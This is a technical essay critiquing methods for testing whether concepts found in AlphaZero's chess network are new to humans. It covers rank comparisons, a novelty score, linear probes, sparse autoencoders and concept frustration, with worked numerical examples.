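In layer 19, the last layer of the network's trunk, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than those from human games, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, which is part of the policy, they span 227 more. Schut and colleagues treated the number of directions, called the rank, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. They took the differences as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts missing from human games, and searched for new concepts in these two layers.

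The ranks only loosely constrain how much the two sets of directions overlap. At least 412 of AlphaZero's directions in layer 19 must lie outside the human set. AlphaZero's games could contain every human direction plus these 412, or the two sets could have nothing in common, since 7,857 and 8,269 add up to 16,126, which is less than the layer's 16,384 dimensions.

The extra directions might also come from more varied positions rather than from concepts, for example because AlphaZero's games tend to be longer. Schut and colleagues reply that more variety should have raised the rank of the input as well, but AlphaZero's input rank is slightly lower, at 728 against 730 for the human games.

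This reply is not convincing, because a new combination of familiar pieces can add a direction to the network's activations without adding one to the input. Suppose the input has two entries, one for a white rook on e1 and one for a black king on e8. The positions with only one of these pieces are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank 2. The position with both is their sum, (1, 1), so the input rank is still 2. But if the network keeps these two entries and computes a third that is 1 only when both pieces are present, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which have rank 3.

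The input rank may also have too little room to grow to reflect much further variety. Six kinds of piece in two colours on 64 squares make 768 combinations, but 32 are impossible because a pawn can't stand on the first or last row. Both input ranks are just below the remaining 736, which suggests that nearly every piece appears on nearly every square in both sets.

Schut and colleagues also argue that the number of positions doesn't affect the comparison, because 17,184 is more than the number of columns in any layer. The sample is large enough not to cap the rank, but a larger one could still include rare positions that add new directions, and it might add them faster for one set than for the other. They also report no estimate of how much the ranks would vary between samples. If two sets of grandmaster games from different decades also differed by a few hundred directions, a gap of 412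 would be unremarkable.

### The novelty score

The rank comparison covers whole sets of games, so it can't show whether a particular concept is new. To test each concept, Schut and colleagues calculate how well its vector v can be rebuilt from directions in the human activations and, separately, from directions in AlphaZero's.

The researchers get the directions from a singular value decomposition. The first direction is the one that gives the activations in a set the largest sum of squared scores. Each later direction gives the largest sum among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.

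Call the top k directions h₁, …, hₖ for the human games and a₁, …, aₖ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the error left over when v is rebuilt from the human directions, minus the error left over with AlphaZero's:

Nₖ(v) = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

The first minimum is over all values of β and the second over all values of γ. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions approximate the concept more closely.

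Because the directions are orthonormal, the formula simplifies. Multiplying out the first squared error gives

‖v‖² − 2(β₁(h₁ · v) + … + βₖ(hₖ · v)) + β₁² + … + βₖ²

Each β appears in just two terms, −2β(h · v) and β², and their sum is smallest when β = h · v. The smallest error is therefore

‖v‖² − (h₁ · v)² − … − (hₖ · v)²

The same holds for AlphaZero's directions. When one error is subtracted from the other, ‖v‖² cancels, which leaves

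Nₖ(v) = [(a₁ · v)² + … + (aₖ · v)²] − [(h₁ · v)² + … + (hₖ · v)²]

The first bracket is the part of v's squared length that the top k AlphaZero directions capture, and the second is the part that the top k human directions capture. If v has length 1, each part is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the score lies between −1 and 1.

The published definition appears to contain a slip. Schut and colleagues decompose a table Z as UΣVᵀ and build the score from the columns of U, the left singular vectors. But the rows of Z are positions, so each column of U has 17,184 entries, one per position. A concept vector in layer 19 has 16,384 entries, so it can't be a sum of these columns. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, do have 16,384 entries, and they span the directions in activation space. Using U would be correct if the columns of Z were positions, so the mistake is probably in the notation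 and not in the calculation.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose a layer has only three numbers, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The strongest direction is e₁ in both the human games and AlphaZero's games, but the second strongest is e₂ in the human games and e₃ in AlphaZero's.

For example, the concept vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) has length 1. With k = 2, the human directions capture 0.6² + 0² = 0.36 of its squared length, and AlphaZero's directions capture all of it, 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The score is 1 − 0.36 = +0.64, so the concept looks new.

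The human directions capture all of the concept (e₁ + e₂)/√2, which is about (0.71, 0.71, 0), and AlphaZero's directions capture half of it. Its score is therefore −0.5, which means it is more typical of human games than of AlphaZero's.

With k = 3, the set for the human games gains e₃ and the set for AlphaZero's games gains e₂. Both sets now span the whole space and can rebuild any vector perfectly, so every score is 0. The first concept therefore scored +0.64 because e₃ ranked third in the human games and second in AlphaZero's, not because e₃ was absent from the human games.

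With k = 1, both sets contain only e₁, and every score is again 0. The score depends heavily on the number of directions, and no choice is obviously correct. Schut and colleagues did not use every direction in each set, because AlphaZero's set is larger and would have an advantage. They calculated the score for a range of values of k and accepted a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every value.

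### What the filter removed

Schut and colleagues applied this rule to concepts that had already passed a test of whether a weaker network could learn them. The rule removed 27.1% of them, so about 73% counted as novel.

Scoring random vectors shows roughly how demanding the rule is. Each direction captures, on average, 1/16,384 of the squared length of a random vector in layer 19, whichever games the direction came from. The average score is therefore zero when k is the same for both sets. If the researchers had used all the directions in each set, the average would have been 412/16,384, or about 0.025, in AlphaZero's favour. That small advantage is enough to bias a rule that depends only on whether the score is above zero.

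Many random vectors still pass the test, even though their average score is zero. In the example with k = 2, the score simplifies to v₃² − v₂², where v₂ and v₃ are the second and third entries of v. Swapping these entries reverses the sign, so a random vector is as likely to score above zero as below it. The same symmetry holds for any two orthonormal sets with the same number of directions, as long as they span different spaces, so a random vector has a 50% chance of passing at any single value of k. The chance of passing at every value is lower, but perhaps not by much if a vector's scores at nearby values of k are similar.

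The real candidates passed 73% of the time, so as a group they tend to be captured better by AlphaZero's directions than by the human ones. But the rule sets no minimum difference. A vector would pass if the human directions captured 95% of it and AlphaZero's captured 96%, even though nearly all of it is present in human games.

Requiring a minimum share of v to lie outside the human directions would not be a simple fix either. Even with all 7,857 human directions in layer 19, about 52% of a random vector's squared length lies outside them, so a vector with half its squared length outside them could be noise.

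### Why a familiar idea can get a high score

The candidates could lean towards AlphaZero's directions even if they contain no new ideas, because of how they were extracted. Schut and colleagues took them from AlphaZero's own games, and *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* reports using 3,974 positions from 1,308 games. The method looks for the vector with the smallest L1 norm that separates AlphaZero's chosen lines from its rejected ones. If one of the layer's numbers is zero in all of these lines, the vector gives it no weight, since any weight would increase the norm without helping to separate the lines. A candidate can therefore use numbers that are active only in AlphaZero's games, but not numbers that are active only in human games.

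Suppose the second number in the three-number example is always zero in the lines used for the search. Every candidate then has v₂ = 0, so its score with k = 2 is v₃², which can't be negative. Even a candidate that stands for an old idea would score above zero if it had any weight on the third number. The real layer is far less extreme, but the bias is in the same direction. Researchers could measure it by running the same search on positions from human games and counting how many of those candidates pass. If that share were also close to 73%, the filter would do little to separate new ideas from old ones.

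A second explanation is that some familiar ideas, like zugzwang, are rare in recorded games. If an idea appeared in one in 20,000 human positions, a random sample of 17,184 would contain no examples of it about 42% of the time. If AlphaZero used the idea ten times as often, its sample would contain about nine examples.

Rare ideas that do get into the human sample still come late in the order of directions, because the decomposition ranks directions by their total strength across all positions. In the example, e₃ is one such direction, and its rank is enough to produce a score of +0.64. The score is therefore best read as measuring how prominent a concept is in AlphaZero's games compared with human games. A concept that people lack would probably score high, but so might one that they know well and rarely need.

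Human games are especially uneven in what they cover. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites two earlier studies of game records, which found that the popularity of openings follows Zipf's law in chess and Go. Under this law, popularity falls roughly as a power of rank. If the power is 1, the hundredth most popular opening appears one hundredth as often as the most popular. A sample of ordinary games therefore mostly repeats a few openings and contains very little of the rest, even though strong players have studied much of it. Positions from textbooks, puzzle collections and composed studies would be a better guide to what players know, because people choose them to illustrate ideas rather than for how often they occur.

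### Human positions in AlphaZero's network

All the activations in the comparison between human and AlphaZero games come from AlphaZero's network. The human table contains what the network computes for positions that people reached. These computations can differ a lot from what the players had in mind.

Suppose the position where AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 had come up in a grandmaster's game, and the grandmaster had captured on h5 instead. AlphaZero's network would still have computed whatever leads it to choose the retreat, and those numbers would have gone into the human table. The human directions could then rebuild the concept partly from a position where the player missed it. This would lower the concept's novelty score and might lead the filter to reject it, even if no person had ever understood the idea.

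So the filter can reject new ideas as well as accept old ones. It comes closest to measuring whether people tend to reach the kinds of positions where AlphaZero's network uses a concept. That is related to whether they understand the concept, but a grandmaster can aim for a type of position for years without knowing everything that is possible in it.

### The missing check with known concepts

Schut and colleagues prefer to measure novelty with a number rather than rely on judgement, because people could argue endlessly about whether an idea that resembles old ones is really new. Another reason is that their method returns a vector with no description, which gives a judge little to go on.

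Two researchers who use the same activations and the same values of k will get the same novelty score, but someone still has to choose the human games, the network, the layer and the range of k. None of these choices is purely technical, and the choice of games in particular determines what counts as human knowledge.

As another safeguard, Schut and colleagues searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating scale in chess, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Concepts that separate two such strong versions are probably ones that AlphaZero learned late. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the concepts complex but does not ensure that they are new to people. A network might learn a familiar idea late simply because it is difficult.

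The most direct test of the novelty score would be to apply it to concepts that people certainly have. Schut and colleagues already had vectors for many of these from their tests on labelled concepts, but *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* includes no novelty scores for them, even in its appendices.

The calculation would take little extra work, since the formula needs only the vectors and the two sets of directions. The vectors for the known concepts should also come from AlphaZero's positions, so that any bias from the source affects the known concepts and the unlabelled candidates equally. If hardly any known concepts passed, a 73% pass rate among the unlabelled ones would be good evidence that many of them are unusual in human play. But if most known concepts passed too, the filter would be accepting ideas that have been in chess books for more than a century.

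## Testing whether a feature is a mixture of known concepts

The novelty score compares a concept vector with two sets of games, not with a list of known chess concepts, so a concept that passes could still be a mixture of two of them. To check, a researcher needs such a list, a way to calculate each concept on it for any position, and a test of how well some combination of them predicts the feature.

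### Rebuilding a feature from a list

The simplest test is a regression. The researcher records the feature's activation f on many positions, calculates the known concepts c₁, …, cₙ for the same positions, and finds the weights that bring

f̂ = w₀ + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ

as close as possible to f. The next step is to check the fit on held-out positions, which played no part in choosing the weights. These should come from different games, because consecutive positions in one game are almost identical. The usual measure of fit is

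r² = 1 − (sum of (f − f̂)²) / (sum of (f − average f)²)

An r² of 1 means the list predicts the feature perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the feature's average. The remainder, 1 − r², is the share of the feature's variance that the known concepts don't explain.

A familiar combination of concepts can also produce a large leftover, so a large leftover alone doesn't show that the feature is new. For example, consider the feature that responds when the player has the bishop pair (A) *and* the enemy king has lost its pawn cover (B). If each is true in half of all positions, independently of the other, the best linear fit is 0.5A + 0.5B − 0.25.

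| A | B | Feature | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The squared error is 1/16 in every row. The feature is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The list therefore explains 2/3 of the variance and leaves 1/3 unexplained, even though the feature depends only on A and B.

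With three such concepts, the feature "A and B and C" equals 1 with probability 1/8, so its variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64. The best fit gives each concept a weight of 1/4. A fair yes/no concept has a variance of 1/4, so each one contributes (1/4)² × 1/4 = 1/64. Together they contribute 3/64, which is 3/7 of the feature's variance, or about 43%. For n concepts the share is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls to 27% at n = 4.

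Most chess concepts are true in far fewer than half of all positions, so the linear fit leaves more of the variance unexplained. If A and B are each true with probability p, the fit explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance of "A and B", which is only 18% when p = 1/10.

A linear fit can even explain none of a concept that every club player knows. Endings where each side has one bishop are often drawn if the bishops move on squares of different colours, so players check for this. Let A mean that White's bishop moves on light squares and B that Black's does. The bishops have opposite colours when exactly one of these is true. If A and B are again independent and each true half the time, the best linear fit is a constant 1/2, with an r² of 0.

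Researchers can fix this by adding products of concepts to the list. "A and B" is exactly AB, and "exactly one of A and B" is exactly A + B − 2AB, so including the product reduces both leftovers to zero. But a list of 116 concepts, the number McGrath and colleagues wrote for AlphaZero, has 6,670 pairs and 253,460 triples. With so many candidates, some will match a feature by chance on the positions used for fitting, so checking on held-out positions becomes more important.

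### How long a rule may be

Without a limit on how complicated the combinations can be, no feature would count as new. Every chess concept is a function of where the pieces are and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is, so a rule that listed every position where a feature is active would reproduce it perfectly.

McGrath and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for networks, which can lose or rearrange the information in their input but can't add to it. They compare this to scrambling or encrypting an image's pixels, which preserves the information but makes the image much harder for a person to understand. On this view, a layer is useful because it makes information available to a reader with limited computing power. A test for mixtures needs a similar limit. It should check whether a rule of at most a set length can rebuild the feature from concepts people already have.

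Researchers who label the units of image networks already work with such a limit. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate these labels, describes a method called Compositional Explanations of Neurons. The method combines known concepts with AND, OR and NOT into formulas such as "(grass OR tree) AND NOT house", up to a maximum length that the researcher sets beforehand. It scores a formula by its overlap with the unit, which is the image area where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the area where at least one of these holds. If the formula covers 120 squares of an image, the unit covers 100 and they share 80, the score is 80/140, or about 0.57.

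There are usually too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses a beam search, which keeps the best few short formulas and extends only those. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) compared beam search with a search that is certain to find the best formula. In one test, on an image network called DenseNet, the beam search returned a worse formula in 33% of cases. A feature can therefore look unexplained because the search missed a short formula for it. For example, a beam search could easily miss the idea of opposite-coloured bishops. "White's bishop moves on light squares" overlaps with that feature by exactly 1/3, the same as any unrelated concept that is true half of the time, so the search would not favour it over those concepts.

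The limit makes the question answerable, but any choice of limit affects the answer, because the length of a rule depends on the vocabulary and the permitted operations. A feature for forks in the endgame needs only two terms if the list includes "fork", but a very long rule if the list contains only the locations of pieces. Zugzwang takes one sentence if a rule may refer to "every legal move" and "worse", but it would need an enormous formula if a rule could only combine piece locations with AND, OR and NOT.

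A limit generous enough to rule out every mixture would also rule out ideas that players regard as concepts in their own right. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, defined three human strategies as regions in a space of seven quantities, such as material, mobility and pressure, that a program calculates from the position. Their "king attack" combines high pressure on the enemy king with low vulnerability. If nobody had named it, a test with those seven quantities on its list of known concepts would classify it as a mixture. Banaee and Lowry also set the regions' boundaries by hand, so a different expert might have drawn a region that needs a longer rule.

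Known concepts could help set the limit on rule length. A researcher could remove "fork" from the list, treat it as an unlabelled feature, and record how well the best rule of each length reconstructs it from the remaining concepts. Repeating this for every concept on the list would show how long a rule people typically compress into one idea. A feature that needed a much longer rule than any of them would be a better candidate for a new concept than one that only left some variance unexplained. The result would still depend on the list, but the limit would be based on human concepts rather than the researcher's taste.

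### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In the first large comparison of AlphaZero with a list of human concepts, McGrath and colleagues used the network's activations to predict the concepts. The test for mixtures does the reverse, using concepts to predict a feature. If a layer records the bishop pair perfectly, a probe for it would score 100% whether or not the layer also contains a thousand ideas nobody has thought of. Probes therefore show how much of the human list is in the network, but not how much the network contains beyond that list.

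McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicate positions. They used broad concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety, threats and space, and 116 more specific concepts of their own, such as forks, pins and pawn structure. They trained a separate linear probe for each concept at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training, and used a penalty to keep most of each probe's weights at zero. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input, on an untrained network and on random labels.

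Many probes did well, and even Stockfish's total score, which combines all the parts of its evaluation, could be predicted with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Others did badly at every layer, especially those for concepts about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty is the cause, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe with few non-zero weights can't cover them all. They give a similar example about captures. If the network marks a capturable queen on whichever square it stands, a sparse probe may use only the squares where this happens most often and miss the information on the others.

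The researchers also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish automatically searches further during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to predict the recapture. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to look ahead a little. These errors therefore came from an idea every player knows, which Stockfish handles in its search and AlphaZero handles partly in its network.

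McGrath and colleagues ran one experiment in the direction that a test for mixtures requires, predicting AlphaZero's value output from six of Stockfish's concepts, with a final step that keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The weights for material and space became clearly different from zero after 2,000 training steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility did so after 8,000. When they used only the numbers of pieces, the weights ended up close to the piece values that beginners learn. These results show that familiar concepts describe much of how AlphaZero judges a position. But the value is a single number, and no one has yet applied the same approach to the thousands of features that produce it.

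Probe accuracy levels off in the later layers for most concepts, but it falls for some. Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (how the two sides' pieces combine) are easiest to predict from an early layer and become much harder to predict from later ones. But accuracy for whether the opponent threatens checkmate keeps rising through the last layer. McGrath and colleagues concluded that understanding the later layers will require new methods for finding concepts.

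### Falling accuracy in a chess transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a larger fall and drew a bolder conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre, came from the Strategic Test Suite, the same puzzles that Schut and colleagues used. They trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network.

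In the early layers, the best probes identified the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift from human-like to "alien" representations, and see a conflict between playing well and thinking in ways that people recognise.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game, so that memorised openings are useless. Strong players chose and labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The probes had learned from ordinary chess and now had to recognise the same concepts in Chess960. Three of the results for the sparse vector method, adapted from Schut and colleagues, were:

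| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues summarise the loss as 10–20% and take it as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their detailed results, however, the loss averages only about 7.6 percentage points, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 across the six concepts and three kinds of probe. Most of what the linear probes had learned still worked in the new positions.

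Memorisation is only one possible reason for the drop. The network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so it may represent the whole position less accurately. The probes could also have learned to detect something that happens to accompany knight outposts in the puzzle collection. Training the probes on Chess960 alone gave even lower accuracy for several concepts. Lomasov and colleagues attribute this to harder positions, but the probes also had little data to learn from, with only 40 examples of each concept and 1,024 numbers per activation.

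### Alien, discarded or hidden

A probe that fails on a late layer shows that one method can't detect one concept there. This could have at least four causes, only one of which involves ideas that people lack.

The network may have used the information and then discarded it. Suppose an early layer counts three attackers and two defenders of a pawn, and the next layer keeps only the difference, 1. No probe can recover the 3 and the 2 from that number, even though subtraction is a concept humans already know. Losses like this are especially likely in the transformer, because two of the three probes read only the final item in its sequence, which the transformer uses to score a move. Near the end of the network, this item needs to represent how good the move is, but may no longer include the reasons for that score.

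The information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose two of the layer's numbers are always +1 or −1, and a knight has an outpost exactly when they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear fit to these two numbers explains none of the concept, just as with opposite-coloured bishops, even though their product shows exactly when there is an outpost. McGrath and colleagues suggest both discarded information and non-linear coding as explanations for the falls they saw in AlphaZero.

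Lomasov and colleagues' third probe was a small neural network that reads the whole sequence and can capture some non-linear patterns. Its accuracy also fell with depth, but this is weak evidence against non-linear coding in the later layers, because the probe did worse than the linear probes even where they succeeded. For knight outposts, it reached 62%, against 84% for the linear probe on the sparse vector. In principle, it could have matched the linear probe by using only the final item, so the problem was probably its training or the amount of data.

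The label itself may be the problem. Stockfish's material score is one program's evaluation, with adjustments that depend on the position. McGrath and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, the difference between the two sides' piece counts. In later layers, this difference became easier to predict while Stockfish's score became harder to predict, so AlphaZero still represented material. The researchers take the decline for Stockfish's score as evidence that AlphaZero evaluates material imbalances differently from Stockfish.

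The remaining possibility is that the later layers have replaced human concepts with ones that people don't have. Low accuracy is compatible with this but doesn't support it over the other explanations. Results from AlphaZero also suggest that a network can play well without a fall in accuracy. Schut and colleagues' vectors for the Strategic Test Suite satisfied more than 90% of their conditions in layer 19, at the end of the network's trunk, though their test differed enough that the percentages aren't directly comparable. Positive evidence for new concepts would have to come from trying to rebuild the later layers' features from known concepts.

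### The graph around a new concept

Schut and colleagues came close to this test. To understand the concepts that had passed their filters, they fitted a graph linking these concepts to each other and to human ones. They measured how strongly each concept was present in a sample of positions, then used regression to predict each concept's strength from the strengths of all the others. When another concept's weight was significant at the 5% level, they drew an arrow from it to the predicted concept.

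Schut and colleagues illustrate the graph with the concept behind the bishop move to g5 and the pawn offer on b4. A positive arrow runs from this concept to "space", the territory that White controls, and a negative arrow runs back. Positive arrows run in both directions between the concept and "recapture". The researchers suggest that the plan aims to gain space, which is easier for a player who starts with little, and that it often ends by winning back material.

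This explanation fits the puzzles, but the graph could have supported many others. A positive arrow would suggest that the plan uses space and a negative one that the plan is meant to gain it, so either sign can be read as evidence of a link. The graph also contains 29% of all possible arrows between its 791 concepts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so the average concept has more than 200 incoming arrows. The two with the largest weights give only a very partial description of the concept.

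The arrows reflect real relationships between concepts. When the researchers taught a weaker version of AlphaZero one concept, it improved more on concepts linked to that one than on unlinked concepts, even after they allowed for some concepts being easier to learn. But an arrow shows only that two concepts are related, and almost any chess idea is related to space. Testing whether a concept is a mixture requires knowing how much of its variance the other concepts leave unexplained, and the published account of the graph gives the weights but not this figure. The regressions also used AlphaZero's other unlabelled concepts as predictors, so even a small unexplained variance wouldn't have shown that human concepts alone were enough.

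Schut and colleagues say that this concept includes elements of strategies that players know from other contexts, and that combining them in these positions is what's new. They don't claim that the graph shows where a concept came from. A test for mixtures could confirm that the elements are familiar by finding a short rule that combines them, but it couldn't settle whether anyone had thought of that combination before.

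### Splitting features into smaller features

All of these tests depend on a list of concepts that somebody wrote. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for mixtures without such a list. They started with a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 features, to rebuild the direction of each original feature from a few parts.

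The decomposition used about four parts per feature direction on average. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. A feature for rugby split into sports, words beginning with R, references to Ireland and a few others. Together, the parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

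To check that the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues had a language model describe every feature and every part. They then gave it the descriptions of one feature's parts and asked it to pick that feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the parts are related to the feature, but the four wrong candidates were random features, so a rough idea of the subject would often have been enough to choose correctly.

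The parts also don't single out Einstein, since Max Planck was a famous German scientist too. The unexplained 45% of the variance could include whatever separates Einstein from Planck, or it could come from the small size of the second dictionary. The method also splits only the direction that a feature writes, not the rule for when it is active. Adding the directions for "scientist" and "Germany" doesn't require both to be true, so even a perfect split wouldn't show whether the feature is an AND, an OR or something else.

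Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. If adding a feature helps the smaller dictionary rebuild activations more accurately, the feature carries information that was missing. If the result gets worse, the dictionary now represents the same thing twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They classed a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this measure, a dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 that were novel compared with a dictionary of 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

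"Novel" here means missing from a smaller dictionary, so a feature for a phrase as familiar as "make sure" can count as novel. The two methods would still be useful in chess. A feature that splits neatly into parts for the bishop pair and an exposed king is probably a mixture, even if nobody had listed that combination. Researchers would also need to compare the parts with human concepts, because a mixture of several unknown ideas would split just as neatly. The results for GPT-2 suggest that many features in large dictionaries will turn out to be mixtures, like the feature for knight forks in the endgame.

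### When a missing concept changes the others

A regression treats an unknown concept as an addition to the known ones that accounts for what they leave unexplained. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept frustration* that a missing concept can also change how the known ones relate to each other. In their example, people who believe that the Earth is flat use two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. They expect one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. Depth, a concept they lack, contradicts this expectation, because a traveller who goes down into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once.

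Parisini and colleagues treat each concept as a direction in a network's activations and look at the signs of the similarities between directions. Call the similarity between two known concepts Z, and their similarities with an unlabelled feature S₁ and S₂. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For the two distances, Z is negative. Depth reduces both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are also negative and their product is positive. Z and the product have opposite signs, so the three concepts are frustrated. The strength of the frustration is the absolute value of S₁ × S₂, and each pair of known concepts is assigned the highest strength that any feature produces with it.

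The ordinary similarity between two directions includes differences that have no effect on the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a simple classifier to do the task and define the product of two directions u and v as

uᵀFv, where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

Here p is the classifier's probability for one input, and g is the direction that raises its score fastest. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, and the average covers only inputs with p near that value. Two directions are similar under this measure if moving along either tends to change the classifier's output in the same way.

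The similarity of two directions has to be averaged over inputs because, with a single input, it is always +1 or −1, depending on whether they push the score the same way. Three directions can't be frustrated in that case, because if two of them agree with the feature, they also agree with each other. Frustration appears only when a concept affects the score differently for different inputs.

In 50 simulations of each kind of world, the score was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.0054), while the same calculation with ordinary similarity showed no clear difference (p = 0.118). Parisini and colleagues then generated 600 artificial datasets in which they could control the frustration directly. Frustration reduced the accuracy of models that could use only the known concepts. A network without this restriction was about equally accurate whether the hidden concepts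 opposed or reinforced the known ones, so frustration hadn't made the task itself harder.

The formula for the best possible accuracy shows why. In a simple case, the answer depends on a known concept with weight 1, a hidden concept, and some noise, and the part of the answer that the known concept can't predict has the same variance as the known concept. If the two concepts are unrelated, the accuracy is ½ + arctan(1)/π, or 75%. If the hidden concept tends to push the answer the same way as the known one, the known concept's weight might become 1.5, and accuracy rises to 81%. If it tends to push the other way, the weight might become 0.5, and accuracy falls to 65%.

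A regression on an incomplete list of concepts can give the listed concepts the wrong weights. The known concept's true weight is 1 in all three cases, but a researcher who left out the hidden concept would measure 1.5 or 0.5. Omitted concepts could similarly distort the weights in McGrath and colleagues' value regression and the arrows in Schut and colleagues' graph.

Parisini and colleagues also tried two tasks with real data. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and the intensity of the sentiment as the hidden one. The other was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the hidden one. In both tasks, the frustration between the two known concepts fell when they added the hidden concept to the model.

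The evidence is weak. For each task, p = 0.0488, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the statistical test treats ten rounds of training as independent even though their data overlap. The score depends on the single most frustrating feature, so a larger dictionary has more chances to produce a high score. The researchers also picked each hidden concept in advance because it would frustrate the other two. A high score shows that a list lacks something relevant to the task, but that may be something as ordinary as the pattern on a gull's wing.

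## Using weaker and human-like networks as stand-ins for people

A gap in a list of concepts shows only that the list is incomplete. Researchers have to test players to find out whether they lack an idea, and the best players have little time. Each of the four grandmasters who worked with Schut and colleagues saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and a grandmaster can't unlearn a solution after seeing it. A network can take the same kind of test on thousands of positions, and researchers can measure how often it fails before any teaching. They can also copy the network, teach each copy something different and compare the results.

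Schut and colleagues first tested whether earlier versions of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They kept only the concepts that an earlier version could learn, then scored those for novelty before presenting them to people.

### Positions where two versions disagree

Schut and colleagues searched only positions where the policies of two AlphaZero versions, 75 Elo points apart, ranked different moves first. If both rank the same move first, AlphaZero probably learned the idea behind it before the last stretch of training.

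A disagreement doesn't always mean the stronger version has learned something. The weaker version may have the better move, or the two moves may be equally good, as with the two replies to the Ruy Lopez that the four AlphaZero runs split between. The comparison also uses the policies without search, so it keeps some positions where both versions would choose the same move after searching.

### Choosing and teaching a student

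Each candidate vector v needs prototypes, which are positions that strongly show the concept. To find them, the researchers run AlphaZero's search on a position and compare the chosen line with a rejected one. The position is a prototype if the chosen line scores at least as high along v as the rejected line at every step.

Even a meaningless vector will have some prototypes. If it had a 50% chance of passing each step, independently of the others, it would pass all ten steps of a ten-move line in one out of 1,024 positions. The real share is probably higher, because successive positions in a line are similar. Prototypes are therefore not evidence that a vector represents anything, and that evidence has to come from teaching.

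The student should understand chess but not the concept. The researchers pick it from AlphaZero's checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, using a measure called the overlap:

overlap = (prototypes where student and teacher rank the same move first) / (all prototypes tested)

The researchers use the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2 as the student. With 50 prototypes, this means it agrees with the teacher on at most 9. Choosing the latest one makes it less likely that the student fails just because it plays badly.

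The student trains on a random part of the prototypes, and the researchers keep the rest for the test. Training reduces

loss = sum of KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)) over the training prototypes x

where πₜ(x) and πₛ(x) are the teacher's and the student's move probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single position, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over all moves, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three moves the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.91. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it falls to about 0.12, and both networks now rank the same move first.

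The student receives only positions and move probabilities, not the concept vector, so it can learn from anything the positions have in common.

### Comparing prototypes with random positions

Almost any lessons from a much stronger teacher should help a weak student, so Schut and colleagues trained other copies of the student on positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games. The only requirement was that the positions contain a meaningful plan. They then tested both kinds of student on both kinds of position.

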